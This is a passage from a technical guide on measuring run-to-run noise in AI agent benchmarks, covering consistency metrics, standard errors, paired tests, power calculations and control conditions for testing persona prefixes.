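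In *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025) measured the intraclass correlation (ICC) on GAIA, a benchmark of questions that call for web searches, calculations and work with files. They ran GPT-4o and GPT-5, both with web search, 64 times on each question. The ICC ranged from 0.304 to 0.774.

Each of these variances (σ_w²) is half the share of questions on which two independent runs should disagree. If an agent solves a task with probability p, the variance within that task is p(1 − p), and two independent runs give different outcomes with probability 2p(1 − p). The last column of the table doubles the published variances to give the expected share of disagreements.

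| GAIA level | Model | Success rate | ICC | Two runs disagree on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (easiest) | GPT-4o | 22.7% | 0.561 | 16% |
| 1 | GPT-5 | 62.3% | 0.774 | 11% |
| 2 | GPT-4o | 23.2% | 0.662 | 12% |
| 2 | GPT-5 | 54.2% | 0.745 | 13% |
| 3 (hardest) | GPT-4o | 6.6% | 0.304 | 9% |
| 3 | GPT-5 | 44.2% | 0.629 | 19% |

Two runs of GPT-5 disagree on about 19% of the hardest questions, compared with 9% for GPT-4o, whose runs mostly agree because they almost always fail. Mustahsan and colleagues describe GPT-5 as much more consistent on these questions, and its intraclass correlation (ICC) is twice that of GPT-4o. GPT-4o's ICC is low because its success rates hardly differ between questions, so most of the variation comes from occasional lucky successes.

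The ICC thus depends on the mix of tasks as well as the agent. It can show whether a benchmark separates easy tasks from hard ones for a given agent, but a tester who wants to know how many outcomes will change on a rerun should calculate the disagreement directly.

Mustahsan and colleagues also recommend trusting an accuracy gain only if the ICC rises with it, which seems too strict. On 50 questions from FRAMES, a benchmark that requires combining facts from several documents, GPT-5 scored 77% and GPT-4o 64%, but GPT-5 had the lower ICC (0.496 against 0.735). GPT-5's individual answers were less repeatable, but 64 runs per question average out most of this noise, so the accuracy gain can still be real.

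The method overestimates the ICC when each question has few runs. For GPT-4o on the hardest GAIA questions, it gave 0.428 with two runs per question and 0.304 with 64. With only two runs, average scores differ between questions partly by luck, and the calculation counts some of that variation as a difference in difficulty.

### Consistency in more recent models

Rabanser and colleagues score consistency on a scale from 0 to 1. For each of T tasks, they calculate p̂ₜ, the share of runs that succeeded, and then average over the tasks:

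C_out = (1/T) Σₜ (2p̂ₜ − 1)²

With five runs per task, as in the study, a task scores 1 if all runs succeed or all fail, 0.36 if one run differs from the other four, and 0.04 if the split is three to two. In one of the study's examples, an airline's agent approves the same refund request in three of five attempts, which gives almost the worst possible score. An earlier preprint stated the calculation incorrectly, so the published version is the safer source for anyone reusing the measure.

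Under this formula, an agent with a 50% chance of success on every task should score 0, but with only five runs per task, uneven splits between successes and failures raise its expected score to 0.2. Very strong and very weak agents are also bound to score well, since an agent that succeeds in 90% of its runs, or in only 10%, cannot score below 0.64.

The study tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, the newest of which were GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. The tasks were 165 questions from GAIA and 26 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench, in which the agent serves a simulated customer. Earlier research had found errors in the other 24 airline tasks. The researchers set the temperature to 0 except for reasoning models, which ran with their default settings because users can't choose their temperature. They acknowledge that temperature 0 may make agents seem more reliable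 than they would be at the temperature that gives the best accuracy.

Outcome consistency was low for all the models, and the newest ones did not reliably improve on both benchmarks. Agents tended to choose similar kinds of actions from run to run but performed them in different orders. The time and money they spent on the same task also varied considerably, especially on GAIA.

Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models can solve a task in more ways and therefore vary more. That may be right, but the formula scores repeated failure as highly as repeated success, so weaker models' scores could also come from tasks they never solve.

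On GAIA, consistency tended to rise steadily with question difficulty for some models and fall steadily for others. It was generally not lowest at medium difficulty, where one might expect the most variation because agents nearly always solve easy tasks and fail hard ones. A tester therefore can't predict how much an agent's runs will vary from a task's difficulty label.

### Benchmarks where most results repeat

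Some benchmarks give much more repeatable results. *ContractBench* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents handle temporary links and access tokens correctly. In a typical task, an agent receives a download link that soon expires and must use it in time without altering a single character. The released data include 733 model-task pairs with at least two runs each, and usually three. In 86.6% of these pairs, every run had the same result.

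The table compares this figure with those for agents on other benchmarks, including the OSWorld and AgentLens results from the opening example. The SWE-bench Verified figures are calculated from pass@5 and pass^5.

| Agent and benchmark | Runs compared | Tasks with the same result every time |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-range agent, AgentLens | 5 | 50% |
| DeepSWE-preview with R2E-Gym, SWE-bench Verified | 5 | 63% |
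| Devstral-2 with nano-agent, SWE-bench Verified | 5 | 73% |
| 25 models, ContractBench | mostly 3 | 87% |
| GPT-6 Astra, OSWorld | 5 | 96% |

The number of runs explains part of the difference. If an agent has an 80% chance of solving a task, three runs will all agree 52% of the time, but five will all agree only 33% of the time. Three matching results are therefore weak evidence that a task is stable.

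Success rates close to 0% or 100% also make results repeatable, as with GPT-6 Astra on OSWorld. In the study by Wang and colleagues, some of the agreement came from repeated failure. All 38 models failed the same task out of 33, and several scored 0% overall. An agent that never succeeds is perfectly repeatable, but that doesn't show how it would behave on tasks it can solve.

The environment is also tightly controlled. The tasks use a virtual clock, so a slow connection can't make a link expire early. A seed fixes every random element, and a program, rather than another model, checks the agent's requests. The agent also has limited freedom, because the server accepts a link or token only if the agent follows the rules exactly. In a software project, by contrast, an agent can search, edit and test in many orders. No experiment has varied these features one at a time, so it is unclear how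 much each contributes.

Even with these controls, 13.4% of the combinations had mixed results, and eight tasks accounted for most of them. Many of these tasks involved short deadlines or limits on how often the agent could send requests, where a slightly different plan can change the outcome. Wang and colleagues attribute the variation to the agents' changing strategies. They report using temperature 0 throughout, but some of their models are reasoning models, for which Rabanser and colleagues could not set a temperature, so those models may have been sampling as usual.

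### Noise from websites, simulated users and machines

Most environments are less controlled. For GAIA, Rabanser and colleagues gave their agents access to the live internet, where a page can change or fail to load between two runs. They ran τ-bench in an isolated simulation that compares the final state of a database with the correct one. Consistency was generally higher on τ-bench, as expected if an unpredictable environment adds noise. But the benchmarks also differ in difficulty and in the range of actions they allow, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the live web.

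Simulated users can also make runs differ. In τ-bench, a language model plays the customer and may phrase the same request differently in each run, even when the agent's temperature is set to 0.

Time limits can turn a slow run into a failed one. Mustahsan and colleagues stopped any attempt that reached 120 seconds and counted it as wrong, while Rabanser and colleagues allowed ten minutes for GAIA and five for τ-bench. If the provider's servers are busy, an agent may run out of time on a question it would otherwise have answered. Memory and processing power also affect scores. Anthropic found a six-point difference between resource settings on Terminal-Bench 2.0. Resource changes from one run to the next add to the run noise, but a change that occurs only between the baseline and the prefixed runs looks like an effect of the prefix.

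Agents may recover from brief faults, but the evidence is weaker than it looks. Rabanser and colleagues injected faults such as timeouts and server errors into 20% of calls, and most models lost little accuracy. But according to their published pseudocode, the test program retried each affected call up to three times, with a 30%, 50% and then 70% chance of recovery. All three retries fail only about 10% of the time, so an agent would have received an error in about 2% of its calls.

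Grading can vary as well. Mustahsan and colleagues used a language model to decide whether each answer was correct. They expected this to add little noise but did not check whether the model graded the same answer the same way twice. A tester can check this by regrading saved answers, without rerunning the agent.

Removing these sources of noise makes a prompt's effect easier to detect, but the result may understate how much the agent varies in use. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this trade-off for their virtual clock, which leaves out network delays, and recommend that anyone deploying an agent also test it in real time.

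## Standard errors and the number of runs

In the opening example, an agent solved 43 of 50 tasks without a persona prefix and 46 with it. This is a gain of six percentage points, with a standard error (the typical size of the chance error) of about five points. The result is therefore consistent with the prefix helping, having no effect or doing slight harm. Calculating the standard error also shows whether more runs or more tasks would settle which of these is true.

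### Task noise and run noise in one score

Let pᵢ be the probability that the agent solves task i, and p̄ the average of these probabilities over all N tasks. If a tester picks one of the tasks at random and runs the agent on it once, the outcome (1 for success, 0 for failure) has a variance of p̄(1 − p̄). The law of total variance splits this into two parts:

p̄(1 − p̄) = (1/N) Σᵢ (pᵢ − p̄)² + (1/N) Σᵢ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)

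The variance of a single pass/fail result has two parts. Task noise exists because some tasks are harder than others, and run noise exists because an agent can pass a task on one run and fail it on the next. An agent that solves the same 43 of 50 tasks every time has only task noise, and an agent with an 86% chance on every task has only run noise. In both cases the total variance is 0.86 × 0.14 = 0.12.

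Because the total is the same however it divides, a single run is enough to estimate the standard error of a score:

SE = √(p̄(1 − p̄) / N)

The standard error is 4.9 percentage points for 43 out of 50 and 3.8 points for 46 out of 50. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on each side of the measured rate and should contain the true value in 95% of such experiments. For 43 out of 50, it runs from 76% to 96%.

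*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends reporting the standard error beside every score. Its formulas assume that the tasks are a random sample from a much larger hypothetical set. Benchmark developers usually select tasks by hand, which can introduce bias. The standard error accounts for chance variation in which tasks were selected, but not for this bias.

### Run noise on a fixed set of tasks

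When a tester repeats the same tasks, their difficulty stays the same and only run noise remains. Each task contributes a variance of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) to the number of successes. Dividing that number by N to get a success rate divides its variance by N²:

Var(score from run to run) = (1/N²) Σᵢ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)

Tasks that the agent always or never solves add nothing to the sum, and a task it has a 50% chance of solving adds the most, 0.25. With twice as many tasks of the same mix, the sum doubles but N² quadruples, so the standard deviation is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of tasks. Bjarnason and colleagues measured a median standard deviation of 1.5 points for coding agents on 500 tasks. On 50 comparable tasks, it would be 1.5 × √10, or about 4.7 points.

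Testers who have run the baseline twice can estimate the standard deviation of the difference between the two totals by counting the tasks on which the runs disagree. If the runs disagree on M tasks, the standard deviation is about √M tasks. This works because two identical runs disagree on task i with probability 2pᵢ(1 − pᵢ), which is also that task's contribution to the variance of the difference.

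In *Improving Repair Agents with Cause-Chain Diagnoses*, Smytzek, Eberlein and colleagues (2026) ran five coding agents on the 300 tasks of SWE-bench Lite, with and without an automatically generated diagnosis of the bug in the prompt. One agent, mini-SWE-agent with the model Qwen3.5, solved 196, 198 and 201 tasks in three runs with the diagnosis. Two of these runs disagreed on 73 tasks, so a difference of about √73 ≈ 8.5 tasks, or 2.8 percentage points, between their totals would be normal, even though the three totals look very stable.

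Results for individual tasks give a much better estimate of run noise than a few run totals, which can easily be close together by luck. Wang demonstrates this with a simulation of five runs on 100 tasks, each with a 50% chance of success. The estimate from the five totals had about 500 times the variance of the estimate from individual tasks. It typically missed the true run variance by about 70%, compared with about 3% for the task-level estimate. With K runs per task, the task-level estimate of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) is the observed success share times the failure share, multiplied by K/(K − 1).

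The formula assumes that chance affects each task separately. If a busy server causes timeouts throughout one run, many tasks fail together, and the totals vary more than the formula predicts.

### The difference between two prompts

If the tester had used 50 tasks for the baseline and 50 different ones for the prefix, the two errors would combine as

SE_unpaired = √(SE_A² + SE_B²)

where A and B are the two conditions. For 43 and 46 successes, this gives 6.2 points. But the tester used the same tasks twice, and a task that is hard without the prefix is probably hard with it too. A paired comparison takes advantage of this by calculating the difference Dᵢ for each task and then the standard error of the average difference:

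SE_paired = √(Var(Dᵢ) / N)

With one run per prompt, Dᵢ is 1 for a task gained, −1 for a task lost and 0 for an unchanged one. For g gains and l losses, the formula becomes

SE_paired = √(g + l − (g − l)²/N) / N

Suppose the agent passes five tasks only with the prefix and two only without it. The standard error is then √(7 − 9/50) / 50, or 5.2 points, and the 95% interval for the effect runs from −4 to +16 points.

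Pairing helps because the variance of a difference is Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B), and the covariance is positive when the same tasks are hard under both conditions. If both scores have the same variance and a correlation of 0.5, pairing halves the variance of the difference. Pairing can't remove run noise, because the random variation in one run is unrelated to that in the next.

Smytzek and colleagues tested mini-SWE-agent with Claude Haiku 4.5 on a larger benchmark. The agent solved 168 tasks without the diagnosis and 201 with it, gaining 43 and losing 10. For this 11-point improvement, the formula gives a standard error of 2.3 points and a 95% interval of 6.4 to 15.6 points. The researchers used a different method and got an interval of 6.7 to 15.7 points.

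### McNemar's test

McNemar's test uses only the tasks whose outcome changed. If the prefix has no effect, each change is equally likely to be a gain or a loss, like the toss of a coin. The p-value is the probability of a split at least as uneven as the observed one:

p = 2 Σₓ C(g + l, x) / 2^(g + l), for x from 0 to the smaller of g and l

For five gains and two losses, this is 2 × (1 + 7 + 21) / 128, or 0.45. A prefix with no effect would produce a split at least this uneven almost half the time.

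The same totals can hide other splits, with different standard errors and p-values:

| Tasks gained | Tasks lost | Paired standard error | Exact p | Mid-p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 3.4 points | 0.25 | 0.13 |
| 5 | 2 | 5.2 points | 0.45 | 0.29 |
| 7 | 4 | 6.6 points | 0.55 | 0.39 |

None of these p-values is close to the usual threshold of 0.05. Five gains and no losses would give p = 0.06, and six would give p = 0.03. The agent failed only seven tasks in the baseline run, so to reach significance on the exact test, it would have to pass at least six of those seven with the prefix and still pass every task it passed before. Even seven gains with one loss would give p = 0.07.

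The last column of the table uses the mid-p version of the test, which is less strict than the exact test because it subtracts the probability of the observed split from the exact p-value. *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* (Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake, 2013) calculated how often each version raises a false alarm in 9,595 scenarios with 10 to 100 pairs and no real effect. At a nominal rate of 5%, the exact test averaged 2.0%, so it is more cautious than it needs to be and misses real effects. The mid-p version averaged 3.5% and never exceeded 5%. The paper recommends the mid-p version and advises against both the exact test and the "continuity-corrected" approximation. The software library described in *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) uses the two versions that the paper advises against, switching from one to the other at 25 changed tasks.

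### What a repeat would show

A McNemar test on single runs doesn't show how the result would differ if the tester reran everything. Two very different agents could each produce five gains and two losses.

An agent without run noise might solve five tasks with the prefix that it always fails without it, and fail two that it always solves without it. Every repeat would then give the same seven changes. A second agent might always solve 36 of the tasks and have a 50% chance on each of the other 14, with or without the prefix. It would also average 43, and any two of its runs would disagree on seven tasks on average. The difference between two of its totals would have a standard deviation of √7, or 2.6 tasks, so the next repeat could easily show three fewer tasks solved with the prefix. The p-value is 0.45 for both agents because the test uses one outcome per task and prompt, so only repeated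 runs can tell them apart.

Smytzek and colleagues repeated their runs and compared every run with the diagnosis to every run without it for the same agent and model. All 55 comparisons were significant, with gains of 23 to 137 tasks, so none of the improvements depended on one lucky run with the diagnosis. But the 55 tests are far from independent, because they reuse the same tasks and many of the same runs. For Claude Haiku 4.5, each agent had only one run without the diagnosis.

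### Treating repeated runs as a cluster

Ten runs on 50 tasks give 500 outcomes, but these are not 500 independent observations. For the agent that always solves the same 43 tasks, treating the outcomes as independent would give a standard error of √(0.86 × 0.14/500), or 1.6 points. The correct figure is still 4.9 points, because the nine extra runs add no information about how the agent would do on other tasks.

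Runs of the same task form a cluster, a group of related observations. The simplest correct method is to calculate each task's share of successful runs under each prompt, take the difference, and apply the paired formula to these N differences. N is the number of tasks, regardless of how many runs each has. The resulting standard error already includes the run noise left after averaging, so that noise doesn't need to be added separately.

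*AgentRewind* (2026), a study of agents that can undo their mistakes, uses this method on 82 tasks. It averages each task's runs before pairing, and warns that pairing individual runs would overstate statistical significance.

Tasks can be related to one another as well, for example if several of them involve the same code repository. For clusters c of related tasks, the paired standard error becomes

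SE_clustered = (1/N) √(Σ_c (Σᵢ in c (Dᵢ − D̄))²)

where D̄ is the average difference. If the differences within a cluster tend to go the same way, they add up before squaring and the error grows. Miller calculated such errors for single scores on DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, and found them to be three times as large as the ordinary ones. In SWE-bench Lite, two software projects supply 191 of the 300 tasks. If a prompt change helps with one project's code in particular, the ordinary formula would understate the uncertainty.

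### A claim about these tasks or about tasks of this kind

Which standard error is right depends on the claim. For a claim about the benchmark's own tasks, only run noise matters. With K_A runs of the baseline and K_B runs with the prefix, it is

SE_run = (1/N) √(Σᵢ [p_Aᵢ(1 − p_Aᵢ)/K_A + p_Bᵢ(1 − p_Bᵢ)/K_B])

This error shrinks towards zero as the tester adds runs. The right standard error for a claim about tasks of this kind is the paired one, computed from the task-level differences. More runs can't reduce it below the level set by task noise.

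The agent without run noise gained five tasks and lost two with the prefix, so the prefix raises its score on these 50 tasks by exactly six points. The estimated gain on other tasks of the same kind is also six points, plus or minus about ten.

Wang considers the narrower claim appropriate only if the questions matter in themselves, as with a famous unsolved problem or a driving test whose questions are public. He criticises Terminal-Bench's published confidence intervals because they cover only run noise.

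### The gain from pairing and averaging

Wang measured both kinds of noise in more than 100,000 comparisons between pairs of models. In paired comparisons, run noise was usually larger than task noise, because models of similar ability tend to find the same questions hard. Averaging several answers per question can therefore make a comparison much more sensitive. His example is HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, with models that solve about half of them:

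| Method | Standard error of the difference | Difference needed for p < 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Unpaired | 6 points | 11 points |
| Unpaired, with averaging | 4 points | 8 points |
| Paired | 4 points | 8 points |
| Paired, with averaging | 1–2 points | 2–4 points |

Either method alone leaves one kind of noise in place, which is why the combination gains so much more.

Averaging over runs should help a prompt comparison even more than a comparison of two models, since the same model is on both sides and the tasks should be about equally hard for it. The closest evidence in the paper is a comparison on SWE-bench Verified of two training runs that started from the same model. Task noise was only about a sixth of run noise, so averaging 36 evaluation runs would cut the total standard error to about a quarter of its single-run value.

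On CRUXEval, a test of understanding code, run noise was the larger part of the total noise at a temperature of 0.8 and the smaller part at 0.2, although the total was similar. Miller explains why lowering the temperature may not help. Suppose true-or-false questions have success probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1. At temperature 1, the task variance is 1/12 and the run variance is 1/6, for a total of 1/4. Averaging over runs could remove the run variance, which is two thirds of the total. At temperature 0, the model always succeeds on questions whose success probability was above 0.5 and always fails the rest. The total is still 1/4, but all of it is now task variance, which averaging over runs can't reduce.

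Wang suggests that, with one run per model, the paired standard error is roughly the standard error of a single score, √(p̄(1 − p̄)/N). In the example of 43 and 46 tasks, this quick estimate is 4.9 points, compared with 5.2 from the full calculation. The theory behind it assumes that both models are equally likely to solve any given task, and that most tasks are either very easy or very hard for them. The first assumption is exactly true if a prompt change has no effect.

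The theory also implies that one score varies from run to run with a standard deviation of √(p̄(1 − p̄)/(2N)). For the success rates that Bjarnason and colleagues report, the formula gives 1.2 to 1.5 points, and they measured 0.7 to 1.8. The theory fits GAIA less well. It predicts that two runs of GPT-5 would disagree on about 24% of the questions, whereas Mustahsan and colleagues' data imply 11% to 19%, depending on the difficulty level. The theory is good enough for planning an experiment but can't replace measuring the noise.

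### How many runs a comparison needs

Before running anything, a tester can calculate how many runs it would take to detect an effect of a given size. If scores vary from run to run with a standard deviation of σ, the difference between two averages of n runs has a standard error of σ√(2/n). To be detected reliably, a true difference Δ must exceed this error by a factor of z_α/2 + z_β, which gives

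n = 2(z_α/2 + z_β)² σ² / Δ²

The value z_α/2 is 1.96 for a false-alarm rate of 5%. The value z_β is 0.84 for a power of 80%, meaning that the test would miss a real effect of this size one time in five. With σ = 1.5 points and Δ = 2 points, n is 2 × 2.8² × 2.25 / 4 = 8.8, so the tester needs nine runs per condition. Bjarnason and colleagues give these figures for the smallest, median and largest standard deviation in their study:

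| True difference | σ = 0.7 points | σ = 1.5 points | σ = 1.8 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 8 runs | 36 runs | 51 runs |
| 2 points | 2 runs | 9 runs | 13 runs |
| 5 points | 1 run | 2 runs | 3 runs |

Detecting an effect half as large takes four times as many runs. A standard deviation estimated from ten runs is uncertain by about a quarter, so the number of runs needed, estimated here as nine, could be anywhere from 5 to 14.

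The formula also covers only run noise, so nine runs are enough for a claim about those 500 tasks but not necessarily for a claim about software tasks in general. For that, Miller calculates the number of tasks:

N = (z_α/2 + z_β)² (ω² + v_A/K_A + v_B/K_B) / Δ²

Here v_A and v_B are the average variances between runs of a single task, and ω² is the variance of the prompt's true effect between tasks. In his example, ω² is 1/9, both run variances are 1/6, and the benchmark has 198 tasks. The smallest detectable difference is 13.2 points with one run per condition, 7.5 with ten runs, and 6.6 with unlimited runs. Running 1,980 different tasks once would lower it to 4.2 points, using the same total number of runs as running 198 tasks ten times.

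New tasks are therefore at least as useful as repeats, and how much more useful depends on ω². If the prompt has nearly the same effect on every task, ω² is close to zero and only the total number of attempts matters, so repeats are almost as good and take less work than writing new tasks. To estimate ω² from a pilot study, the tester has to subtract the remaining run noise from the variance of the task-level differences. When Wang skipped this correction with five answers per question, his estimates of task noise were off by about 70%.

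Power calculations also help interpret a result of "no difference". *Science Prediction Universe* (2026) lists the observed difference for each pair of configurations, along with the smallest difference the test could have detected with 80% power. In the 50-task example, the smallest detectable difference is 2.8 × 5.2, or about 15 points. The agent already solved 86% of the tasks, so it could improve by at most 14 points, which is less than the test could reliably detect.

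### Small benchmarks

Most of these formulas rely on the central limit theorem, which says that averages of many independent values approximately follow a normal distribution. This approximation can be very inaccurate on small benchmarks. If an agent solves all 50 tasks, its estimated standard error is zero, as if the agent could never fail. If it solves 48 of 50, the 95% interval extends above 100%.

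Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, simulated thousands of benchmarks with known success rates to see how often 95% intervals based on the normal approximation contained the true value. With 100 questions, the intervals did so only 92.5% of the time. They recommend other methods for benchmarks with fewer than a few hundred questions, whereas Wang considers the normal approximation acceptable above about 100. At that size, the intervals miss the true value 7.5% of the time instead of 5%, which matters less than ignoring clusters or run noise. For 20 or 50 tasks, there is little reason not to use the better methods, since they are easy to apply.

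For a single success rate p̂ from one run of N tasks, the Wilson interval performed well in the simulations:

[p̂ + z²/(2N) ± z √(p̂(1 − p̂)/N + z²/(4N²))] / (1 + z²/N)

With z = 1.96, the Wilson interval for 43 successes out of 50 is 74% to 93%, compared with 76% to 96% from the normal approximation. For 50 out of 50, the Wilson interval is 93% to 100%. A Bayesian method did equally well. It first assumes that all success rates are equally likely, and after s successes and f failures, the interval is the middle 95% of a Beta(1 + s, 1 + f) distribution. The exact Clopper–Pearson interval is also safe, but usually wider than necessary.

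The bootstrap is a popular alternative that needs no formula. The tester draws N tasks at random from the benchmark, allowing repeats, recalculates the score, and does this thousands of times. The interval is the middle 95% of the resulting scores. If each task was run several times, the tester draws it together with all its runs. Smytzek and colleagues used a paired bootstrap for their intervals, which is reasonable with 300 tasks. But Bowyer and colleagues found that bootstrap intervals were also too narrow on small benchmarks, because resampling 20 tasks can't reveal kinds of tasks that are missing from them. They found that clustered standard errors failed on small samples too, and recommend a Bayesian model that represents the clusters directly in those cases.

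The mid-p version of McNemar's test is suitable for comparing two prompts on a small benchmark with one run each. With several runs each, a tester can use the sign-flip test in Chandrahas's library. If the prompts are interchangeable, a difference of +0.4 on a task could just as well have been −0.4. The software therefore flips the signs of the differences at random many times and counts how often their average is at least as far from zero as the observed average. With one run per prompt, the sign-flip test gives the same p-value as the exact McNemar test.

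Sample-size formulas based on the normal distribution also need a small correction, because they treat the standard deviation as known. *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* (2026) ran 27 independent attempts by models to improve their own scaffolds, and the changes in score had a standard deviation of 11.9 points. The normal formula gives a detectable change of 6.4 points, while the t distribution, which allows for uncertainty in the standard deviation, gives 6.7. The correction is much larger with only three or four runs per condition.

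## Choosing the prompt changes and the control conditions

Repeated runs can show that an agent solves three more tasks with a persona prefix than without one, but not why. The persona may have caused the gain, but any extra text might have had the same effect, the provider might have changed its servers between the two sets of runs, or the grader might favour one style of answer. Testers can separate these causes by adding control conditions that differ from one another in a single respect.

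### A ladder of five conditions

For the prefix "You are a meticulous expert.", a tester could use these conditions:

| Condition | Text before the task | What the difference from the row above isolates |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | None | |
| Rerun control | None | Noise alone |
| Neutral prefix | "You are reading a message." | Having any text of this form in this place |
| Irrelevant persona | "You are a devoted gardener." | Having a role at all |
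| Persona under study | "You are a meticulous expert." | The content of this particular role |

The neutral prefix matches the expert persona in word count, punctuation and opening, but it assigns no role. Prefixes with the same number of words can have different numbers of tokens, so the tester should count tokens as well. All the prefixes also have to go in the same place, because a sentence may have a different effect in the system prompt than in the user's message.

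*Scientific Agents* (2026) used a similar series of prompts to test long profiles of scientific professions on 4,531 questions. The baseline prompt was "You are a helpful assistant." The other conditions were the profile's opening sentence alone, a general guide to scientific rigour with the same ten headings as the profile, a complete profile from another field, and the matching profile. The two complete profiles typically differed in length by only 0.05%. *The Quine Test* (2026), which studied models' descriptions of themselves, used both a rerun of the baseline and a neutral 529-word text about ocean currents as controls.

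A neutral prefix is the right control for edits that add text, but some edits replace words instead. For those, *Compared to What?* (2026) proposes using a paraphrase as the control, one that changes about the same share of tokens as the edit being tested.

A developer who only has to decide whether to ship the expert sentence can compare it with the baseline, using a rerun control to judge the noise. The other conditions matter for explaining the result or applying it to other prompts.

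### The ladder with invented scores

Suppose the tester runs each condition 20 times on the same 50 tasks. The agent always solves 36 of them and has about an even chance on each of the other 14, so its total typically varies by about two tasks from run to run.

| Condition | Average number of tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 43.0 |
| Rerun control | 43.2 |
| Neutral prefix | 45.3 |
| Irrelevant persona | 45.5 |
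| Persona under study | 45.9 |

If the tester ran only the first and last conditions, they would see a gain of 2.9 tasks with a standard error of about 0.6. That gain is too large to attribute to run noise, so the tester might report that expert personas help agents.

The full ladder suggests instead that most of the gain comes from adding a prefix, rather than from the role it assigns. The two sets of baseline runs differ by 0.2 tasks, which is well within the noise, so the tester can pool them into one average of 43.1. The neutral prefix adds 2.2 tasks to this average, about four-fifths of the total gain of 2.8. Assigning the role of a gardener adds another 0.2, and changing the gardener to a meticulous expert adds 0.4. Both increases are smaller than their standard errors.

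The persona's content may still matter. The agent scored 0.6 tasks higher with the expert persona than with the neutral prefix, with a 95% interval from −0.6 to +1.8, so the content could add almost two tasks. To claim that it makes no practical difference, the tester would need an equivalence test, which checks whether an effect is smaller than a chosen limit. The tester should also try other neutral sentences, since "You are reading a message." might have an effect of its own.

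### How neutral is neutral text?

Neutral text often has some effect in published experiments. *FinPersona-Bench* (2026) gave financial agents a persona with an investment mandate. Some agents received the mandate only at the start, some received it at every step, and some received regulatory boilerplate of the same length at every step. The boilerplate changed the agents' behaviour slightly (p = 0.041), while repeating the mandate had an effect about ten times as large. The boilerplate condition was needed to rule out the possibility that repeating any text would have the same effect as repeating the mandate.

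Neutral text can account for a larger share of the effect. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) put biographical facts about a persona in the prompt and measured an effect of 0.88 on its own scale. Neutral questions and answers of matched length produced an effect of 0.33 to 0.36, about 40% as large.

*Selection, Recombination, or a Fresh Solve?* (2026) investigated why models became less accurate after reading several proposed solutions to a problem. Solutions to unrelated problems reproduced much of the loss, and the remaining difference was indistinguishable from zero. But this control text was not neutral, since 104 of the 192 wrong answers it led to matched an answer from one of the unrelated problems. Some models may simply have copied those answers.

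An irrelevant persona can also hurt performance. If the gardener persona distracts a coding agent, the expert persona will look good by comparison. *PsyAgent* (2026) acknowledges this problem with its own control, a profile of a different character that matched the original's length to within about three tokens on average. Because the character was different, the profile may have contradicted other parts of the prompt. This is a good reason to compare the persona under study with both the neutral prefix and the irrelevant persona.

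Leaving out the neutral prefix limits what a study can conclude. In *Passing Coarse Marginal Checks Can Be Cheap* (2026), adding any of the tested personas reversed a model's choice in one situation. The study didn't include a prefix of equal length without a persona, so the results can't show whether the personas' meaning or the mere presence of extra text caused the reversal.

### What the conditions have to share

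Apart from the prefix, every condition needs the same tasks, scaffold, tools, sampling settings, computing resources and grader. Each run should start from a freshly reset environment. If the environment uses seeds, the tester should give each run within a condition a different seed and use the same sequence of seeds in every condition. A persona that makes an agent more thorough may also make it reach the step limit before it finishes. That is a real effect of the prefix at that limit, but it may disappear at a higher one.

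Rules for unfinished runs can bias a comparison even when they are the same in every condition. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) measured how fine-tuning changes a model's behaviour. When a model ran out of tokens before answering, Kaplan discarded the attempt and asked again. A later experiment suggested that this had hidden part of the change, because the change was stronger in the longest chains of reasoning. If a prefix causes more crashes or timeouts, dropping those runs would likewise make the prefix look harmless. The safest rule is to count these runs as failures and report their number for each condition.

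When a language model plays the user, the tester can keep that model and its instructions the same across runs, but the simulated user's messages will still differ once the agent's replies do. The comparison then measures the prefix's effect on the whole interaction, including the simulated user's reactions.

A provider can update a hosted model without changing its name, so the tester should request a dated version where one exists. Kirgis and colleagues, whose work Kaplan reviews, tested ChatGPT-5 twice under the same name, two months apart, and found that the balance of harmful and helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed. Kaplan's readings of one unmodified model also varied by up to about three percentage points between instances of his own server.

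Testers should interleave the conditions. Suppose someone runs all the baselines on Monday and all the persona runs on Tuesday, and a slower server on Tuesday makes the agent fail two more tasks per run through timeouts. The persona will appear to have caused those failures. If the tester instead runs the first task under all five conditions in random order, then the second task, and so on, the slowdown affects every condition about equally.

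The rerun control has to be part of this rotation. Two sets of baseline runs made back to back on one server would agree more closely than runs made on different days, so the tester would underestimate the noise.

### Checking that the task is still the same

A prompt change can alter the task by accident. Xu, Han and colleagues (2026), in *AgentPerturb*, have a separate language model review each edit before they use it. It checks four things:

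- The edit changes only the intended part of the input.
- The goal and the expected result are the same as before.
- At least one path to the solution remains.
- The task still runs.

If an edit fails any of these checks, the researchers reject it and generate another. A language model can miss a subtle change of meaning, so it helps if they also read a sample of the edits themselves. A persona prefix is the same for every task, so they have to check it against each one. The prefix "You are a cautious accountant." doesn't change what most programming tasks require, but in a task that involves payments, it could reasonably lead an agent to ask for approval first. If the benchmark has nobody to give approval, the agent fails because it followed its prompt.

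Prefixes can also lead an agent to role-play. An agent given a pirate persona may write to a customer in pirate slang, and a persona may contradict a system prompt that already describes the agent as an airline employee. Text that assigns no role can also affect the content of the output. Kaplan replaced a model's reasoning with supposedly neutral passages, including one about planning a trip to Kyoto. Most of the answers after that passage were about the trip, so he switched to repeated dots and a repeated stock sentence. Searching the trajectories for words from the prefix is a quick way to find such cases.

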